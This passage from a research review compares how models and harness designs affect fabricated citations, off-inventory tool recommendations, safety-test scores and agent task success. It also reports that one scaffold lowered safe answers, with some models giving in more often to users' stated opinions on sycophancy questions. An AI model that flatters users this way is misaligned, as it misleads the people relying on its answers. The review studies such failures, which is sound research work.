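*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* comes closest to testing whether the same architecture helps every model equally with citations. Its models had no search tool, so it covers only the part of the architecture written into the prompt. It tested two commercial models (Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o) and two small open-weights models (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion). Each model answered 144 questions from six academic areas under five prompts.

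The basic prompt asked for one paragraph with five references. Three others each added something:

- a range of publication years, typically five years long and always ending in 2025
- a survey of several approaches, with eight references
- an instruction not to claim access to memorised training documents

The last prompt combined all three. A program then compared each reference with its closest matches in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, another catalogue of research, and gave each match a score:

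score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The program labelled a reference as existing if it scored at least 0.85, and as fabricated if it scored below 0.60 or had no match. It left the rest unresolved. Each cell in the table gives the share of references labelled fabricated, then the share labelled existing.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
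|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 15.7% / 38.1% | 28.1% / 23.5% | 36.9% / 6.8% | 44.2% / 9.0% |
| Range of years | 34.7% / 11.9% | 45.1% / 1.9% | 39.4% / 1.1% | 45.5% / 1.4% |
| Survey | 16.1% / 47.5% | 30.2% / 20.3% | 43.6% / 3.8% | 54.7% / 2.0% |
| No claims about training data | 16.5% / 34.9% | 31.7% / 17.5% | 39.8% / 4.5% | 41.0% / 7.8% |
| All three additions | 35.9% / 10.6% | 45.2% / 0.5% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 50.7% / 0.1% |

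The models rank in mostly the same order across prompts. Claude Sonnet had the lowest fabrication rate under every prompt, and Qwen had the highest. GPT-4o did better than Llama under three prompts but worse under the two that set a range of years. This reversal may not be real, because the confidence intervals overlap and the program left more of Llama's references unresolved. If fakes were as common among the unresolved references as they were in the manual check, GPT-4o's rate would be only about 3 or 4 percentage points higher than Llama's under those two prompts.

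The sizes of the effects differ between models much more than the order does. Setting a range of years raised the fabrication rate by 19 percentage points for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o, but by less than 3 for Llama and Qwen. The survey prompt raised it by only 0.4 points for Claude but by 10.5 for Qwen.

The small models' share of existing references fell little under the range of years, perhaps because they had few to lose. Claude's share fell the most in percentage points but the least in relative terms. Claude lost 69% of its existing references, while GPT-4o lost 92% and the two small models lost 84%.

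The survey prompt raised Claude's share of existing references from 38.1% to 47.5% and lowered Qwen's from 9.0% to 2.0%. Because these effects have opposite signs, changing the scale can't remove the interaction. The paper suggests that Claude had a large enough stock of real references to draw on. This fits the capability account, since a request for more sources helps only a model that has learned more sources.

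At most 2.7% of the models' references fell outside the required range of years. Some of the references that no longer counted as existing may have been real papers with the wrong date, because a paper whose year is off by more than one can score at most 0.85. But a wrong year can't by itself pull a score below 0.60, so it doesn't explain why more references were labelled fabricated. The models probably recalled too few recent papers and generated fake ones to fit the range.

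Each condition used only one wording, so another way of asking for recent papers might have a different effect. Further training could also change a model's response, as it did in Naboulsi's comparison of base and post-trained models.

### A list of permitted names

*Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* (2026) tested stronger measures on a different outcome. It used a website that recommends engineering software from an inventory of 82 tools, and counted any recommendation outside that inventory as an error.

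The researchers could switch three features on or off. The first added database records of relevant tools to the prompt, including their names. The second added a list of all 82 names and an instruction to recommend nothing else. The third required the answer in JSON, a structured text format, with compulsory fields for each tool's name and identifier. The table shows the share of recommended names that were not in the inventory. Each figure is based on 144 answers. They tested the first three models in January 2026 and their successors in February.

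| Features | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 74.0% | 59.2% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 67.3% |
| Records | 17.6% | 35.5% | 13.2% | 13.7% | 26.2% | 17.4% |
| List | 9.7% | 22.2% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| JSON | 74.0% | 80.0% | 72.1% | 85.4% | 82.6% | 77.3% |
| Records and list | 7.5% | 22.6% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 16.3% | 4.5% |
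| All three | 5.3% | 11.3% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

The full design improved all six models by similar amounts, between 55 and 63 percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 improving the most. Relative improvements differed widely, as GPT-5.2's rate fell 18-fold and Claude Sonnet 4.6's only about fivefold. Google's models ran at a lower temperature than the others, which may explain some of the differences between companies.

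The gap between models looks wider when measured per answer. With all three features, 91.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers contained at least one name outside the inventory, compared with 32.6% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's. Claude had a higher error rate, and it also had more chances to make a mistake because it recommended 19 tools per answer to Gemini's eight.

The researchers classified the 197 most common names outside the inventory, which covered about three quarters of the mentions. Real tools that the website didn't list made up 59% of the classified mentions, near-misses of listed names 23%, and vague labels such as "Practical Tips" 18%. None of the 197 was an invented product. Invented names may be more common among the rest, because a model is unlikely to invent the same name many times. The study therefore shows how well models keep to a list. The nearest equivalent for citations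 would be citing a real paper that is not in the agent's library.

The instruction to use only listed names was in the prompt, and no code enforced it, so the results still depended on how well each model complied. The selection rule from the previous section prevents models from differing in this way.

### When a required field makes things worse

The effect of the JSON requirement depended on both the model and the rest of the design. On its own, the requirement raised the error rate of all six models by 6 to 25 points. When the models also had the records and the list, it lowered the rate by 11.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and changed the other four models' rates by at most 2.2 points.

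*Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* suggests that a compulsory field pushes the model to write a name even when it has no list to choose from. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test a version in which the model could leave the field empty. Measurement could also explain part of the rise. In a check of 50 answers, the program that extracted tool names missed 28, and 27 of those were in free-text answers with none of the features. If the program finds more of the unlisted names in JSON answers, the error rate will seem to rise.

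An answer template with a required reference field might have a similar effect on an agent whose search found nothing. A designer could easily test this by letting the model write "none found" in the field, much as Sethi and colleagues' status line let it report a failure.

### Harness comparisons on other tasks

Studies that vary the whole harness have mostly measured safety or task success. *Safety Under Scaffolding* is by far the largest, with 60,112 answers from six models on four safety tests. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds:

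- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls
- a critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the first draft
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers

ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 points on average. Map-reduce lowered it by an average of 7.3 points, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1, while Llama 4 gained 0.9. On questions that test whether a model gives in to the user's opinion, the average rose by only 0.4 points, although Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

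Part of the loss may have come from how map-reduce passes on information. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the model saw them again only when it combined the partial answers. The research systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied lost sources in a similar way.

Starace found even larger differences on general-assistant tasks. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. GPT-5.5's scores on those questions varied by only 6 points across the three scaffolds. Opus's 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting those attempts as failures reduces it to 14 points. ReAct also had a different set of tools, so the gap doesn't come from the structure of the loop alone.

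A scaffold that works well for one model can work poorly for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder questions, the best result of any combination, when it wrote a complete plan and then carried it out in a fresh context. With the same scaffold, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% on the easier questions, its worst result at that level.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The Claude models fit this prediction on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of the three Claude models, so better models may not make the choice of scaffold unimportant.

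*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* tested three models with each of four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold reduced GPT-4o's average score from 0.667 to 0.400. ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, which suggests a general effect. But because identical runs gave different results, as described earlier, the test is too small to show whether particular scaffolds suit particular models.

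### Why the shares differ so much

The table shows how much of the variation between these studies' published averages comes from the model, the architecture and the interaction between them, using the same calculation as the invented two-by-two example. The figures for *Safety Under Scaffolding* leave out Gemini 3 Pro, which has no results for one of the four tests.

| Study and outcome | What the calculation includes | Model | Architecture | Interaction |
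|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*: fabricated references | All four models, five prompts | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| | Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o only, five prompts | 34% | 65% | 1% |
| *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation*: names outside the inventory | Six models, all six designs | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| | Six models, only the four designs that show the model some listed names | 57% | 38% | 6% |
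| *Safety Under Scaffolding*: safe answers | Five models, four ways of answering | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*: tasks solved | Three models, four scaffolds | 19% | 70% | 11% |

The architecture's share ranges from 18% to 96%, and much of that range comes from which models and designs are compared. In the citation study, the model seems to matter most when all the models are included, but the prompt matters most when the two small models are left out. In the tool study, the model has the larger share once we exclude two of the six designs, which never gave the model the contents of the inventory. With all six included, the architecture seems to explain almost everything.

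The shares due to the model and the architecture also depend on the outcome being measured. No model could have known the contents of a private inventory from its training, so only the architecture could supply the right names. In the citation study, the prompts contained no references, so every correct one had to come from the model's memory. In each study, the factor that could supply the missing information had a large share.

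Published shares can also be much smaller than the ones in this table, because some studies divide up the variation between individual results. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* attributes 2.9% of this variance to the scaffold and 0.8% to the model. These figures come from the same test as the 70% and 19% in the table and are in the same ratio, but they are smaller because most of the variation is between tasks.

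*Safety Under Scaffolding* reports that the scaffold explains 0.5% of the variance, the model 1.5% and the interaction between them 0.5%. The choice of safety test explains 15.1%, and 77.6% remains within each combination of model, scaffold and test. The scaffold's small share is still compatible with one of the three scaffolds lowering the rate of safe answers by 7.3 points.

None of the harness comparisons checked whether references exist, and the study that did check gave its models no tools. The shares in the table therefore can't show how much of an agent's citation fabrication comes from its model and how much from its tools. Fan and colleagues' test of search is more relevant and found only a small interaction, but it covered just two leading models.

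*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* proposes repeating its five prompts with retrieval switched on. The prompt that specifies a range of years would be the most informative. If Claude and GPT-4o invented more references under that prompt because they knew too few recent papers, a search tool that finds such papers should remove most of the increase. If the increase remained when the search returned enough suitable papers, lack of knowledge could not be the whole explanation.
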